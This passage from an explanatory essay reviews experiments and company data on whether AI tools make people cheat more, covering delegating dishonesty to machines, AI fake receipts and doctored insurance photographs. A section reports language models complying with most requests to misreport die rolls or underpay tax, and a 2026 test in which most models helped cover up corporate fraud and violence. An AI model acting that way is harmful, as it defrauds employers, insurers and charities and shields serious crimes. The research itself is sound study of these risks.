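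Third-party reporting works because an employer usually has no reason to help a worker cheat. It can fail when the owner of a small firm helps a cousin who works there cheat, or when a merchant agrees to print a false amount. This kind of fraud depends on a willing accomplice, not a fabricated image, and AI doesn't make accomplices easier to find.

### Who takes an easier chance first

When Congress changed the rule on dependents, the change applied to everyone. But people choose whether to forge a receipt with an image generator, so the first to try it are unlikely to be typical.

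The other two experiments by Houdek and colleagues show how strong this sorting can be. In the first, 622 Czech and Chinese participants predicted ten die rolls per round. Of those who could choose a version for the last round, 30% picked the cheatable one, 25% picked the honest one, and the rest let the computer decide. Those who picked the cheatable version claimed an average of 7.33 correct predictions out of ten, compared with 6.07 among people in a no-choice group whom the computer had assigned to the same version. The standardized reports are about 47% and 21%.

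The people who picked the cheatable version had already claimed more than the others in the practice round, before they knew they would have a choice. Their average claim rose from 6.56 to 7.33 after they chose it, while the people the computer had assigned to it claimed about as much as before. This increase didn't recur in the other two experiments, so it may have been due to chance or may depend on the details of the game.

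The third experiment moved online and offered 1,001 English-speaking participants a £1 prize for predicting two coin tosses. Among those who later chose the cheatable version, an estimated 34% had lied in the practice round, compared with 17% of those who chose the honest one. After the choice, the rate was 43%, compared with 32% for people without a choice, a difference just short of statistical significance. Lies are harder to detect with a single guess per round than over ten or 12 rolls.

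Houdek and colleagues also gave people a personality questionnaire. Those who scored higher on honesty-humility, a tendency to be sincere and not to exploit others, cheated less in all three experiments. They were more likely to avoid the version that allowed cheating in only two of the experiments, and these links were weak. A short questionnaire like this would not let an employer identify the people likely to use an AI tool for forgery.

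Before the last round of the experiment with the fee, half of the participants read that only 30% of earlier participants had wanted the cheatable version. The other half read that only 25% had wanted the honest one. Houdek and colleagues expected the first message to put people off, but 67% of those who read it chose the cheatable version, compared with 57% of the others. They suggest that cheating may seem more excusable when few people do it, because little money goes missing, though they can't test this with their data. Participants had guessed that about 72% would choose the cheatable version, so those who read the first message may also have learned that cheats were rarer than they thought. Employers can't count on reducing fake receipts by telling staff that hardly anyone submits them.

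Because of this sorting, the first wave of AI fakes is a poor guide to how the tools affect everyone else. Suppose a company finds that 40% of the employees who used an image generator on their expenses had also inflated a claim. Many of them were probably already inflating claims by other means and switched to a better one, so the 40% doesn't show what the rest of the staff would do with the same software. Researchers who study only the users of a cheating tool will tend to overstate its effect on ordinary people, just as the 47% in the first experiment overstates the effect of the cheatable game on people who hadn't asked for it.

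Sorting also happens in the choice of career. Houdek and colleagues cite studies from India in which students who cheated on a laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs, and one from Denmark in which honest people were drawn to the public sector. If people inclined to cheat gather where checks are weak, forged documents will be common in some firms and almost absent in others, and a survey that averages across firms could miss the difference.

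General-purpose assistants weaken this sorting in one respect. Customers of a receipt-printing shop had to seek it out, which few people would do without a dishonest purpose. Someone who already uses a chatbot to draft emails and plan trips can also use it to forge a receipt when her expense form is due, and she never had to choose a setting that allowed cheating. She is more like the participants whom the computer assigned to the cheatable game. They also cheated, but less than half as much as the people who chose that game.

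## Experiments in which people hand the dishonest act to an AI system

Someone who asks a chatbot for a fake receipt leaves the forging to software, which may make the act feel less like their own. The main evidence on this kind of delegation comes from 13 experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Nearly everyone who reported die rolls themselves was honest, while most people who set a goal for a machine that reported for them cheated. Because the machine didn't make cheating any easier, the experiments test whether delegation weakens people's sense of responsibility, not whether easier forgery tempts more people to forge.

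### From typing a number to turning a dial

In the first experiment, 597 Americans recruited online saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four ways of reporting. One group typed in the numbers themselves. Another wrote rules telling a simple program what number to report for each possible roll. A third group chose whether to train the program on honest reports, reports with some inflated numbers, or reports that always gave a 6. The last group set a goal on a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

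The second experiment had 801 participants and the same four groups, except that people offered a program could also choose to report for themselves. About half of those people used the program, whichever version they were offered. The table gives the share who were honest, with 95% confidence intervals. For the second experiment, the three lower rows cover only those who used the program.

| Way of reporting | Honest, roughly | Interval, first experiment | Interval, second experiment |
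|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in the numbers | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting the dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues expected the vaguer methods to produce more cheating because they let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. They did not expect honesty to drop among people who wrote rules, since a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" makes its author's intent clear.

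They had also predicted that more people would choose to delegate when the method was vague, but this did not happen. People who chose the dial cheated about as much as people who had to use it. In Houdek and colleagues' guessing games, by contrast, those who chose the cheatable version cheated far more. The dial seems to have led many people to cheat who would otherwise have reported honestly, rather than attracting habitual cheats.

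Letting people decline the program still limited cheating. If the half who reported for themselves were as honest as the group without a program, about 45% of everyone offered the dial cheated, compared with 85% of those who used it.

### Why saved effort cannot explain the rise

As in other die-roll tasks, people who reported for themselves could already cheat without effort. The program saved work by replacing ten reports with one dial setting, but it saved honest people just as much. Nobody faced punishment. Under the cost-benefit rule, only the gain and the moral cost could then influence whether people cheated.

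Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35 points, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and a complete cheat could earn up to 60. Cheating could therefore add at most 25 cents in every group, but about 5% of participants cheated by hand and about 85% cheated with the dial. Most of the difference must come from cheating feeling less wrong with the dial, or from people not seeing the dial as a way of cheating at all.

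The group that wrote rules helps separate two possible causes, moral distance and the chance to avoid stating the lie. These people could not hide behind a vague instruction, yet about 20 percentage points fewer were honest than among those who typed in the numbers. Moral distance could explain that drop. Honesty fell further, from 75% to 15%, with methods that let people avoid stating the lie, much as Dana, Weber and Kuang's participants avoided learning what their choice cost a stranger.

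Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* that AI creates a "convenient moral distance between people and their actions." Agne Kajackaite, an economist who was not involved in the research, suggests in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that lying damages people's self-image less when they only nudge someone else toward it.

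The evidence for this explanation is behavioral. The researchers also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in these and similar answers. Another explanation is that delegation reduces the number of lies a person has to tell. Eight of the ten rolls were below 6, so someone who typed in the numbers and cheated as much as possible had to lie eight times, gaining about three cents each time. With the dial, one decision covered all ten rolls. People may feel worse about telling eight small lies than about choosing one setting, regardless of who or what carries it out.

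Asking for a fake receipt is usually more like writing a rule than setting a dial, because the worker has to state the lie. Setting the dial is more like telling an assistant to get back as much as possible and having it prepare the whole expense claim.

### How much of the effect comes from the design

The size of the dial effect depends partly on how the researchers scored it. Only one of the seven positions, "maximize accuracy," counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have chosen it 14% of the time, which is about the share who were honest. Participants weren't choosing at random, because between a third and a half of those who cheated chose "maximize profit," compared with the sixth expected by chance. But anyone who left the dial in the middle because it looked like a sensible compromise also counted as cheating. If the steps were even, moving one position away from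 accuracy added only about four cents.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the analysis using the numbers people reported instead of the three categories (honesty, partial cheating and full cheating), and the main findings held. So the dial increased overclaiming, but the drop from 95% honest to 15% probably makes the change in people's morals look larger than it was.

The labels may also have encouraged cheating. A dial with a "maximize profit" setting can suggest that the experimenters allow it, whereas a form for typing in numbers does not suggest that false ones are acceptable. The result was similar in a further experiment, where the researchers renamed the two ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit." However, both versions mention profit and present it as a legitimate goal. Real software might also do this, as when a tax program advertises the largest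 refund, but a chatbot's empty text box does not.

The group without a program was unusually honest. In other die-roll experiments, about half of the people who could gain most by lying did so, but here 95% reported all ten rolls correctly. The main reason is probably that the die appeared on the participant's screen, so the researchers knew each true number. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the task tends to make people more honest. Age may also have contributed a little, since participants were about 46 on average, compared with a median of 24 in the experiments Gerlach and colleagues reviewed. By the reviewers' estimate, that difference would lower the share of liars by about six percentage points.

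If people had rolled a real die in private, more of them would presumably have lied when reporting rolls themselves, and the dial would have added less. But a fake receipt stays in a company's files, so the on-screen version may be the better model of an expense claim. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* describes the jump from 5% as "well beyond what we've ever seen before" with this task, though part of that jump reflects an exceptionally low starting point.

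The money was also trivial. Larger prizes seldom lead more people to lie in the laboratory, so the low stakes may not have changed how many participants typed in false numbers. They could matter more for the dial, which some participants may have treated as a game played for a few cents. Nobody has shown that people would use the dial as freely with $60 and their job at stake.

### Asking for a lie in plain language

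People usually instruct chatbots in words. In the third study, 390 people each reported ten rolls themselves, wrote instructions for a chatbot to report them, and wrote instructions for another person to do so, in random order. Afterward they said which numbers they had wanted the chatbot and the person to report.

About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share among people who wrote rules and far below the 85% among people who used the dial. The study did not detect more cheating in requests to the chatbot than in requests to a human. The share of dishonest instructions depended on who judged them. Independent readers found dishonest intent in 40%, while GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, classified 26% as dishonest. Some people may have understated what they wanted, or written more suggestively than they realized. Scientific American quotes one participant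 who left the decision to the agent but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

Two features of the study limit what it can show. Each person wrote to both a human and a machine, and a wish to be consistent could have made the two messages more alike. Participants had also watched a short video of the chatbot following honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, which showed them that cheating was possible and may have led more of them to ask for it.

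The fourth study replaced the die with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting took money from a charity. The researchers removed 41 likely bots and 257 people whose instructions made no sense, which left 695 of the original 993.

In this game, people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human agents to. They intended to declare 82.9% of their income through the chatbot and 85.0% through a human agent. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and neither the human readers nor GPT-4 detected it in the wording of the instructions. For someone who earned a dollar, the difference came to about two cents of declared income and less than one cent of tax. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points across a whole tax system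 would add up to a large sum.

They conclude that people are more likely to ask a machine to cheat for them than to do it themselves, but not necessarily more likely to ask a machine than another person. If so, much of the moral distance comes from delegation itself, and people have always been able to delegate to an assistant or a relative. An AI helper is always available and can come with controls, such as the dial, that nobody would use to instruct a person.

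Not all economic theorists assume that delegation makes people feel less guilty. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who choose AI agents to act for them, and it holds the psychological burden of immoral behavior fixed. AI matters in the model because it changes which actions are possible and how others respond. The plain-language results fit the assumption of a fixed burden fairly well, but the dial results don't.

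### Human helpers refuse more often than models

People and machines differed most clearly in how they carried out the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 other people to follow the die-roll instructions, without telling them whether the writer had intended them for a person or a machine. These agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing could cost them money.

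When an instruction asked for full cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax game, the rates were 26% and 61%. The result did not depend on how people phrased their requests. GPT-4 still obeyed dishonest instructions meant for humans, and many human agents still refused those meant for machines.

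When asked to declare no income in the tax game, human agents and GPT-4 each declared the full amount in 35% of cases. Human agents declared part of the income in another 39% of cases, a compromise between honesty and obedience that GPT-4 made only 4% of the time.

A helper's compliance matters more for forgery than for die rolls. In the games, a participant whose agent refused to cheat could have typed the false number herself, so the refusal couldn't prevent cheating. But a worker who can't use Photoshop needs help to forge a receipt. If 100 such workers each asked one helper, and helpers complied at the same rates as in the die game, humans would produce 42 fakes and GPT-4 would produce 93, even though no more workers wanted to cheat. A colleague would risk dismissal by helping, so might refuse more often than an anonymous participant. However, the old print shops sold fake receipts to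 anyone who paid, so the comparison applies mainly to workers who would have asked someone they knew.

Köbis and colleagues then gave the dishonest die-roll requests to other models. OpenAI's GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98% of them, and Meta's Llama 3.3 followed 79%. The researchers also added reminders, ranging from a general statement about fairness to an explicit ban on misreporting the die. Most reminders reduced cheating, but the general ones often had little effect on the three newer models. Adding the explicit ban at the end of the user's message reduced cheating the most.

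A ban on cheating works poorly as a safeguard if users have to add it to their own requests, because someone who wants to cheat won't. A company that runs its own expense assistant could have the software add the ban automatically, but it has no control over a chatbot that an employee uses on her phone.

Developers have since replaced all four models. *I must delete the evidence* (April 2026) tested 16 models, including newer ones, by instructing them to protect a company's profits and ordering them to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so consistently. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

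Claude Sonnet 3.5 therefore resisted covering up serious crimes but went along with nearly every request to cheat at dice. One possible reason is that developers train models mainly to avoid grave harm, and misreporting a few cents doesn't look harmful. If so, a model's record on serious crime doesn't reliably predict whether it will pad a mileage claim. The 2026 test involved corporate crime rather than a user's small lie, so it doesn't establish how current models treat everyday dishonesty.

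*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, accepts the finding that delegation makes dishonesty more likely. It predicts that dishonest behavior will increase as people use more artificial delegates, partly because developers design these systems to please the user. The prediction depends on how often AI systems comply with dishonest requests, which developers can change, and it assumes that people will want to delegate dishonest tasks.

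### Most participants preferred to do it themselves

After reporting their own results and delegating to both a person and a machine, 74% of participants said they would rather do a similar task themselves next time. The share was the same in the die game and the tax game. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that software should always let people do the task themselves, or make that the default. The tasks in their experiments were short and easy, though, so delegating saved little time. Many people who would happily type in ten numbers hate filling in expense forms. If AI agents take over such paperwork because it is dull, people will delegate without having chosen to cheat, and the vague instructions may then matter.

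People can cheat by choosing a dishonest helper. In a supplementary study, participants saw how several agents had reported past die rolls and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If an expense tool became known for inflating claims, customers could likewise choose it for that reason without ever asking it to lie.

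### Advice that encourages a lie

A chatbot can also influence people who do the lying themselves. For *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) collected advice for and against honesty from human writers and used it to train GPT-J, an early open-source language model, to write similar advice. Another 1,817 people rolled a real die in private and reported the result, most of them after reading one piece of advice. A randomly chosen tenth of the participants received 50 pence for each point they reported.

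Without advice, the average report was 3.99. It was 4.60 among people who read AI-written encouragement to lie and 4.59 among those who read human-written encouragement. The standardized report rose from about 20% to 44%. The researchers told these participants only that the advice was equally likely to come from a person or an AI. Telling another group that an AI had written it made no difference, and their average was 4.62. Participants couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart, guessing the author correctly 49.9% of the time.

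Advice to be honest had no clear effect. The average report was 4.01 after the AI's advice and 3.93 after the human advice, both close to the average without advice. People seem to have used advice as an excuse when it suited them and ignored it otherwise. Those who read advice encouraging them to lie also rated overreporting as more acceptable and more common.

Lying was equally easy in every group, so the effect again comes from a change in how people judged the lie. AI advice was no more corrupting than human advice. The researchers had trained the AI model on deliberately dishonest examples and kept only texts that gave clear and coherent advice. A worker who asks an ordinary chatbot how to fill in her expense form would not normally get such encouragement, so the experiment shows what bad advice can do, but not how often people receive it.

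### Lying to a machine

People often submit expense claims to software. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, paying them two Swiss francs for each winning toss. Some students reported to the experimenter by voice call or text chat. Others used an online form or an automated phone line that played the experimenter's recorded voice.

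Honest reports would average 50% winning tosses. Students claimed about 54% when they spoke to a person, 55.9% when they chatted with one in writing, 60.1% when they reported to a recorded voice, and about 62% when they used the form. Across two rounds of the experiment, the standardized report was 7.6% for calls to a person and 23.4% for the form. Everyone reported in the same words, so reporting to a machine did not make the lie itself any easier.

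The difference came mostly from claims of suspiciously good results. Students were almost three times as likely to claim eight or more wins when they reported to a machine, while claims of six or seven were about equally common either way. This fits the theory that people want to look honest as well as be honest, because a lucky streak is more embarrassing to report to a person who might doubt it.

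In a second experiment, students chose between the form and a call. Those who had reported more wins in an earlier round, and so were more likely to have cheated, chose the form more often, by about four percentage points for each additional reported win.

Maréchal and colleagues collected the data for the first experiment in 2013 and 2014, and their machines were a web form and a recording rather than AI. Many employers moved expense claims from a clerk to an online form before image generators existed, so they may have already lost the restraint that comes from reporting to a person. A chatbot that takes insurance claims could remove that restraint where customers still talk to a person. But the effect may not be general, because in two earlier experiments by other researchers, people lied about as much by phone as by computer.

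### When a machine does the checking

AI can also check claims. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, examined whether people cheat more when an algorithm, rather than a person, does the checking. They had 170 students in Paderborn, Germany, draw a numbered card and report its number. One student per session won €15 for each point reported. Without telling the students, the researchers made nearly all the cards 2s, which let them identify almost every lie.

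Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger lies were more likely to cost the winner money. A winner who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 had a 60% chance of a check and, if checked, a two-in-three chance of a penalty. The lie therefore gave the winner a 40% chance of receiving €15 and a 60% chance of receiving €90, or €60 on average, compared with €30 for reporting honestly.

When students knew these rules, similar shares cheated with a human checker (about 48%) and with an algorithm (49%), and few claimed a 6. When the researchers kept the rules secret, 47.4% claimed a 6 with the algorithm, compared with 20.9% with the human. The total share of cheaters did not differ significantly between the groups, so the secrecy seems mainly to have changed how much cheaters claimed.

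If this result holds, an employer who introduces AI screening for receipts without explaining it might face bolder claims from the staff who still cheat. But explaining it in detail could teach forgers what to avoid. The evidence is thin, however. The 47.4% is 18 of 38 students, and a person still checked the card even when an algorithm made the decisions. Students also risked only a smaller prize, whereas an employee whose fake receipt fails a check could lose her job.

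## Fake receipts, insurance claims and refunds in company records and surveys

Company records show what people do when they could lose a job or an insurance payout for lying, a risk that laboratory participants don't face. But many of the published figures come from firms that sell ways of detecting fakes.

### What AppZen caught

The most widely quoted figures come from AppZen, whose software audits expense claims for large employers. In the 12 months to 15 May 2026, it detected 1,471 AI-generated receipts, worth $148,143 in total, from 745 employees at 174 companies, according to *AI-Generated Receipts Hit 71% of Expense Fraud Flags* (E-Commerce Times, 2026). The AI-generated share of the fake receipts AppZen found rose from zero in March 2025 to about 14% by September 2025 (Financial Times reporting, cited by ICAEW) and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. Before this rise, people who faked receipts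 mostly used templates from specialized websites, according to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026).

The 0% is less striking than it looks, because OpenAI released its image generator on 25 March, so employees had only a week to use it that month. The 70.8% covers only fake receipts, although the headline of PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) applies it to expense fraud in general. A family dinner claimed as a client dinner, for example, isn't counted, because the receipt is genuine.

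A share of fakes also reveals nothing about their number. Templates accounted for practically all of AppZen's fakes in March 2025 and about 29.2% in May 2026. If *r* is the number of template fakes in May 2026 divided by the number in March 2025, then the total number of fakes changed by a factor of

*r* / 0.292.

If employees submitted as many template fakes as before, the total number of fakes more than tripled. If template fakes fell by 40%, the total doubled. If they fell by 71%, the total stayed the same, and if they fell by 80%, it shrank by almost a third. The published figures don't include the number of template fakes, so any of these could have happened.

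AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma has said that fakes of every kind remain an extremely small percentage of receipts. An older AppZen report allows a rough estimate of the rate for AI fakes. According to PYMNTS, the average company in its data processed 200,000 expenses in the second quarter of 2019. At that rate, 174 companies would process about 139 million a year, and 1,471 AI fakes would be one in every 95,000, or about 0.1 per 10,000. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because AppZen's customers and their spending have changed since 2019. In the same report, AppZen found regulatory violations, such as gifts to sanctioned organizations, in two of every 10,000 expenses.

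### Few people, some of them persistent

About two-thirds of the 745 employees, roughly 500 people, submitted one AI fake each. The other 250 or so must have submitted about 970 in total, or nearly four each. At one Fortune 10 company (one of the ten largest in the United States by revenue), 142 employees in 22 countries submitted 340 fakes. Treasury News Network reports that 41% of the offenders at a Fortune 10 company were repeat offenders, and that one employee elsewhere submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50.

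This concentration suggests that some of the fakes came from habitual cheats who had found a better tool. It also fits Houdek and colleagues' guessing games, where people who chose the version that allowed cheating had often cheated before. But most of the people AppZen caught were caught only once. Some may have been trying a fake for the first time, and others may have stopped because their employer found out.

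AppZen has its customers' older receipts, so it could check whether the 745 employees had forged receipts before. If most had submitted template fakes before March 2025, the AI fakes would mainly have replaced those. If few had, and the software used then was good at spotting templates, many of the employees would probably be new to forging receipts. They might still have cheated in other ways, for example by submitting genuine receipts twice.

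### Four in ten American workers

A survey by Emburse, which sells expense-management software, suggests that fake receipts are far more common. Atomik Research questioned 1,000 professionally employed adults in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom online between 5 and 8 May 2026. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 40% of the Americans had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. This includes 19% who had invented a purchase, 15% who had raised the price of a real purchase, and 6% who had replaced a lost receipt for a real purchase. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* (2026) puts the UK figure at 29%.

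The 19%, 15% and 6% add up to 40%, so they are shares of all the American respondents, though some news reports describe them as shares of the workers who had faked a receipt. The 6% who replaced a lost receipt made a false document to support a true claim, which breaks most employers' rules but doesn't take money the employee isn't owed. The other 34% of American respondents admitted using AI to claim too much.

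### Why the two sources disagree

AppZen and Emburse can both be right about how common AI fakes are only if AppZen misses nearly all of them. If the Fortune 10 company has 100,000 employees who claim expenses, then at Emburse's rate 34,000 of them would have used AI to invent or inflate a purchase. AppZen caught 142 people, so its software would have missed more than 99% of those who cheated.

Detection certainly misses some fake receipts. OpenAI attaches hidden data to its pictures that marks them as AI-generated, as Fox Business notes, but Thrift (2026), in *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud*, points out that taking a screenshot removes it. Ian Pay, who heads data analytics and technology at ICAEW, said in November 2025 that he had yet to see an AI receipt that would fool him, though he wouldn't know about any that had.

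The employer's accounts wouldn't reveal the missing cheats either. If each of the 34,000 had submitted one fake $32 receipt, the typical size in AppZen's data, the company would have lost about $1.1 million, which is trivial for a business of that size. So the true number of cheats could be much higher than AppZen's low count, and the employees it catches may be the clumsiest or the most persistent.

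Wording could explain part of the gap. The British release refers to using AI to "generate or manipulate" a receipt, so a worker who used AI to sharpen a blurred photo of a genuine receipt might answer yes. The American release refers to the narrower act of generating a fake receipt, yet more Americans said yes. The release summarizes the answers without printing the questions, so readers can't judge how respondents understood them.

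Careless respondents are another problem. Online panel companies usually reward people for completing surveys, and some click through without reading. If a quarter of the respondents answered a yes-or-no question at random, they would add about 12 percentage points of false confessions. That would badly distort a figure for something rare, but couldn't produce 40% by itself. Nine percent of respondents also said they had built their own AI tools to generate fake receipts. This raises doubts about the panel, because building a tool seems a lot of trouble when free chatbots can already do the job.

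The usual worry with surveys about misconduct is that people hide it. If Emburse's respondents had done so, the true figure would be higher than 40%, which is hard to believe. People risk little by admitting to forgery in an online survey, whether or not they have committed it.

Both companies also have products to sell. Emburse's release quotes an executive who calls AI-powered prevention and detection the only effective defense, and AppZen sells such detection. A dramatic share like 70.8% helps sell fraud software, but Verma's statement that fakes are an extremely small percentage of receipts doesn't, so it deserves more weight than the rest of the publicity. It still covers only the fakes that AppZen can detect.

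AppZen's count is therefore best treated as a minimum, and Emburse's figure is probably much too high. But even if Emburse's figure were ten times too high, 3.4% of American workers would still have used AI to claim too much, about 24 times as many as AppZen found in the invented example.

### The one comparison over time

Emburse also asked about passing off personal purchases as business expenses, which AI does little to make easier. Twenty-seven percent of the Americans said they had done this because of their financial circumstances, up three points from a January 2024 survey. Twenty percent said they had considered it, up 11 points.

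Chance alone could explain the three-point rise. With about 1,000 people in each survey, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly one point to a rise of seven. The surveys also aren't strictly comparable. The first, by YouGov, covered full-time employees aged 18 to 64, while Atomik's covered professionally employed adults of any age.

Claiming personal shopping as a work expense, an older form of cheating, barely became more common. This is slight evidence against a general decline in honesty caused by AI, which should have increased this kind of cheating too. It is weaker evidence about forgery, because workers who claim for their own shopping already have genuine receipts.

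The larger rise in people who had considered it could mean that more workers are now open to cheating. Emburse links expense fraud to money worries and found that 51% of those who had passed off personal purchases as business expenses had paid fees or credit card interest because of slow reimbursement. The starting point for that rise is also uncertain. *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted expense fraud and another 15% were considering it. The 24% matches Emburse's earlier result, but Emburse's figures imply that only 9% were considering it. If both describe the same survey, the rise was five points.

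### Why AI fakes are smaller

AI-generated fake receipts in AppZen's data averaged about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. According to Thrift, the median AI fake was $32, so a few large claims pull the average up. One telecom employee in Australia submitted 11 of the 1,471 AI fakes and claimed $12,900, almost 9% of the total value. Without that person's claims, the AI average would be about $93.

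The cost-benefit rule predicted that easier faking would mainly add small claims. Verma instead suggests that employees keep the sums low to stay under their company's limit for automatic approval. Thrift quotes him contrasting the single large fake that used to be worth the risk of getting caught with "a pile of tiny ones nobody bothers to review."

The limits can't explain the change by themselves, because companies presumably had them when template fakes averaged $182, but they could have contributed in combination with easier faking. Under a $50 limit, a $32 lunch was always safe to invent, but a receipt website's fee of €16.99 a month would have used up more than half of one such claim, whereas an employee with a free generator keeps the full amount.

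On the other hand, faking receipts was already easy before chatbots. According to AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts*, people made more than 3.5 million receipts on the four leading fake-receipt websites in six months. Some of those were probably jokes or replacements for lost receipts, but a tool used that widely can't require much skill. Switching from a template to a chatbot may have saved many forgers only a few minutes.

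Most of the people AppZen caught submitted a single AI fake rather than many small ones. Across all 745 employees, the claims averaged about $199 per person for the whole year, close to the value of one template fake. Some cheats may therefore have split a sum they used to claim all at once, which would have increased the number of fakes without costing the employer more.

The average could have fallen without any change in behavior. India had the most AI fakes but ranked third by value. Australia ranked second by value but wasn't among the top five by number. Meals and taxis cost less in India than in the United States, so the average would fall if a larger share of the AI fakes came from India.

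AppZen could separate these explanations with data it already has, though not with the published averages. If employees are dodging automatic checks, the fakes should cluster just below each company's limit and move when that limit changes. If easier faking is adding small claims, small fakes should also appear at companies where someone reviews every receipt, and the number of large fakes should stay about the same.

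### Altered photographs in insurance claims

Insurers rely on photographs as employers rely on receipts, and people were doctoring them before AI could. Auto Express quotes Zurich's head of fraud describing people who found pictures of written-off cars on salvage dealers' websites and added a registration number. AI image generators make such pictures easier to produce, but none of the three insurers below says how many claims contained an AI-generated picture.

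The Association of British Insurers has the widest coverage. Its members detected 98,400 fraudulent claims in 2024, up 12% from 88,100 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025). Their total value rose only 2%, from £1.14 billion to £1.16 billion, so the average fraudulent claim fell from about £12,900 to about £11,800. This shift toward more but smaller claims came before OpenAI's March 2025 image generator, so it is not by itself a sign of AI. A rise of around 12% in 2025 would only continue the earlier trend.

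Admiral Group's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) reports a much larger increase at the British insurer, with detected fraud in motor, home and travel claims rising 71%, from £50.9 million to £86.8 million in 2025. The company attributes the rise to both exaggerated claims and improved detection. The headline of Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) attributes all of it to the images. Admiral's examples include AI-altered pictures of damaged watches, but also ordinary photographs of broken luggage copied from the internet. According to Insurance News, Admiral called many of the AI images "amateurish," which suggests that ordinary customers made some of them, though more skilled fakes would be harder to detect and count.

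Aviva (2026) reported a record 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, but this was the first year its total included the Direct Line brands it had taken over. Insurance Times adds that the value of detected motor fraud rose 39% and that Aviva was seeing more claims with AI-generated images, but it doesn't give a number for those claims. An AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026) nevertheless attributes the whole £233 million to fraudsters who used AI.

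| Source | Detected fraud | Substitution or expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| Association of British Insurers | 88,100 claims in 2023, 98,400 in 2024 | Neither; a baseline from before the 2025 image tools |
| Admiral | £50.9 million in 2024, £86.8 million in 2025 | Could be either, or better detection |
| Aviva | 18,400 claims worth £233 million in 2025 | Can't tell; the total covers more brands than before |

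Insurance totals also mix everyday dishonesty with other kinds. Exaggerated losses were the most common type of fraud in 2024 and accounted for £466 million, about 40% of the total, according to Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb*. Many of those claims probably came from ordinary policyholders with a real loss, but the rest of the total includes staged accidents and other planned schemes. The average fraudulent claim is also more than 100 times the size of a typical fake receipt. A few hundred large claims could account for a rise in the total value.

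### What policyholders say they would do

Verisk, a data company that works for insurers, surveyed American consumers and reported in *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026) that 36% would consider digitally altering an image or document for a claim even if it broke the insurer's rules. In Karstedt and Farrall's 2002 survey, 22% would consider padding an insurance claim. The difference doesn't show that people have become less honest, because padding a claim means asking for money that isn't due, while someone can break an insurer's rules by brightening a photograph of real damage.

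In a Verisk survey, 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were fueling a rise in digital fraud. This is their opinion about the cause of a rise they hadn't measured, though they see claims every day.

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* found that 55% of Generation Z and 49% of millennials were at least somewhat likely to make a small, rule-bending edit, compared with 12% of baby boomers. Gerlach and colleagues' estimate of how lying declines with age predicts a difference of about 13 points over a 45-year gap, but the youngest and oldest groups here differ by 43. Younger people may find editing so easy that they would do it where their grandparents wouldn't bother, which would support expansion. Or they may edit pictures so routinely that a small change doesn't strike them as dishonest. Verisk's questions can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither explanation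 shows how many claimants have altered anything.

### Refund requests

Refunds look like a likely area for AI-aided fraud to grow, because the sums are small and some shops accept a photograph of a broken item without asking for it back. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) warns that new models can fabricate many of the images businesses now rely on. But nobody seems to have published a reliable count of refund requests with AI-altered photographs. The best baseline is Karstedt and Farrall's finding, from long before these tools existed, that 5% of respondents had claimed a refund they knew they had no right to.

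A retailer could measure the effect even if it couldn't recognize AI images. It would compare "arrived damaged" complaints per 10,000 orders before and after March 2025, separately for goods that customers must return and goods for which a photograph is enough. Worse packaging or rougher delivery should raise both rates. If complaints rose only for the goods that need just a photograph, that would suggest people had begun to fake the damage.

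Customers could already break a cheap item themselves and photograph it, or use a picture from someone else's bad review. The comparison would therefore show how much fraud the easier method added, and a flat rate would suggest that customers had switched methods.

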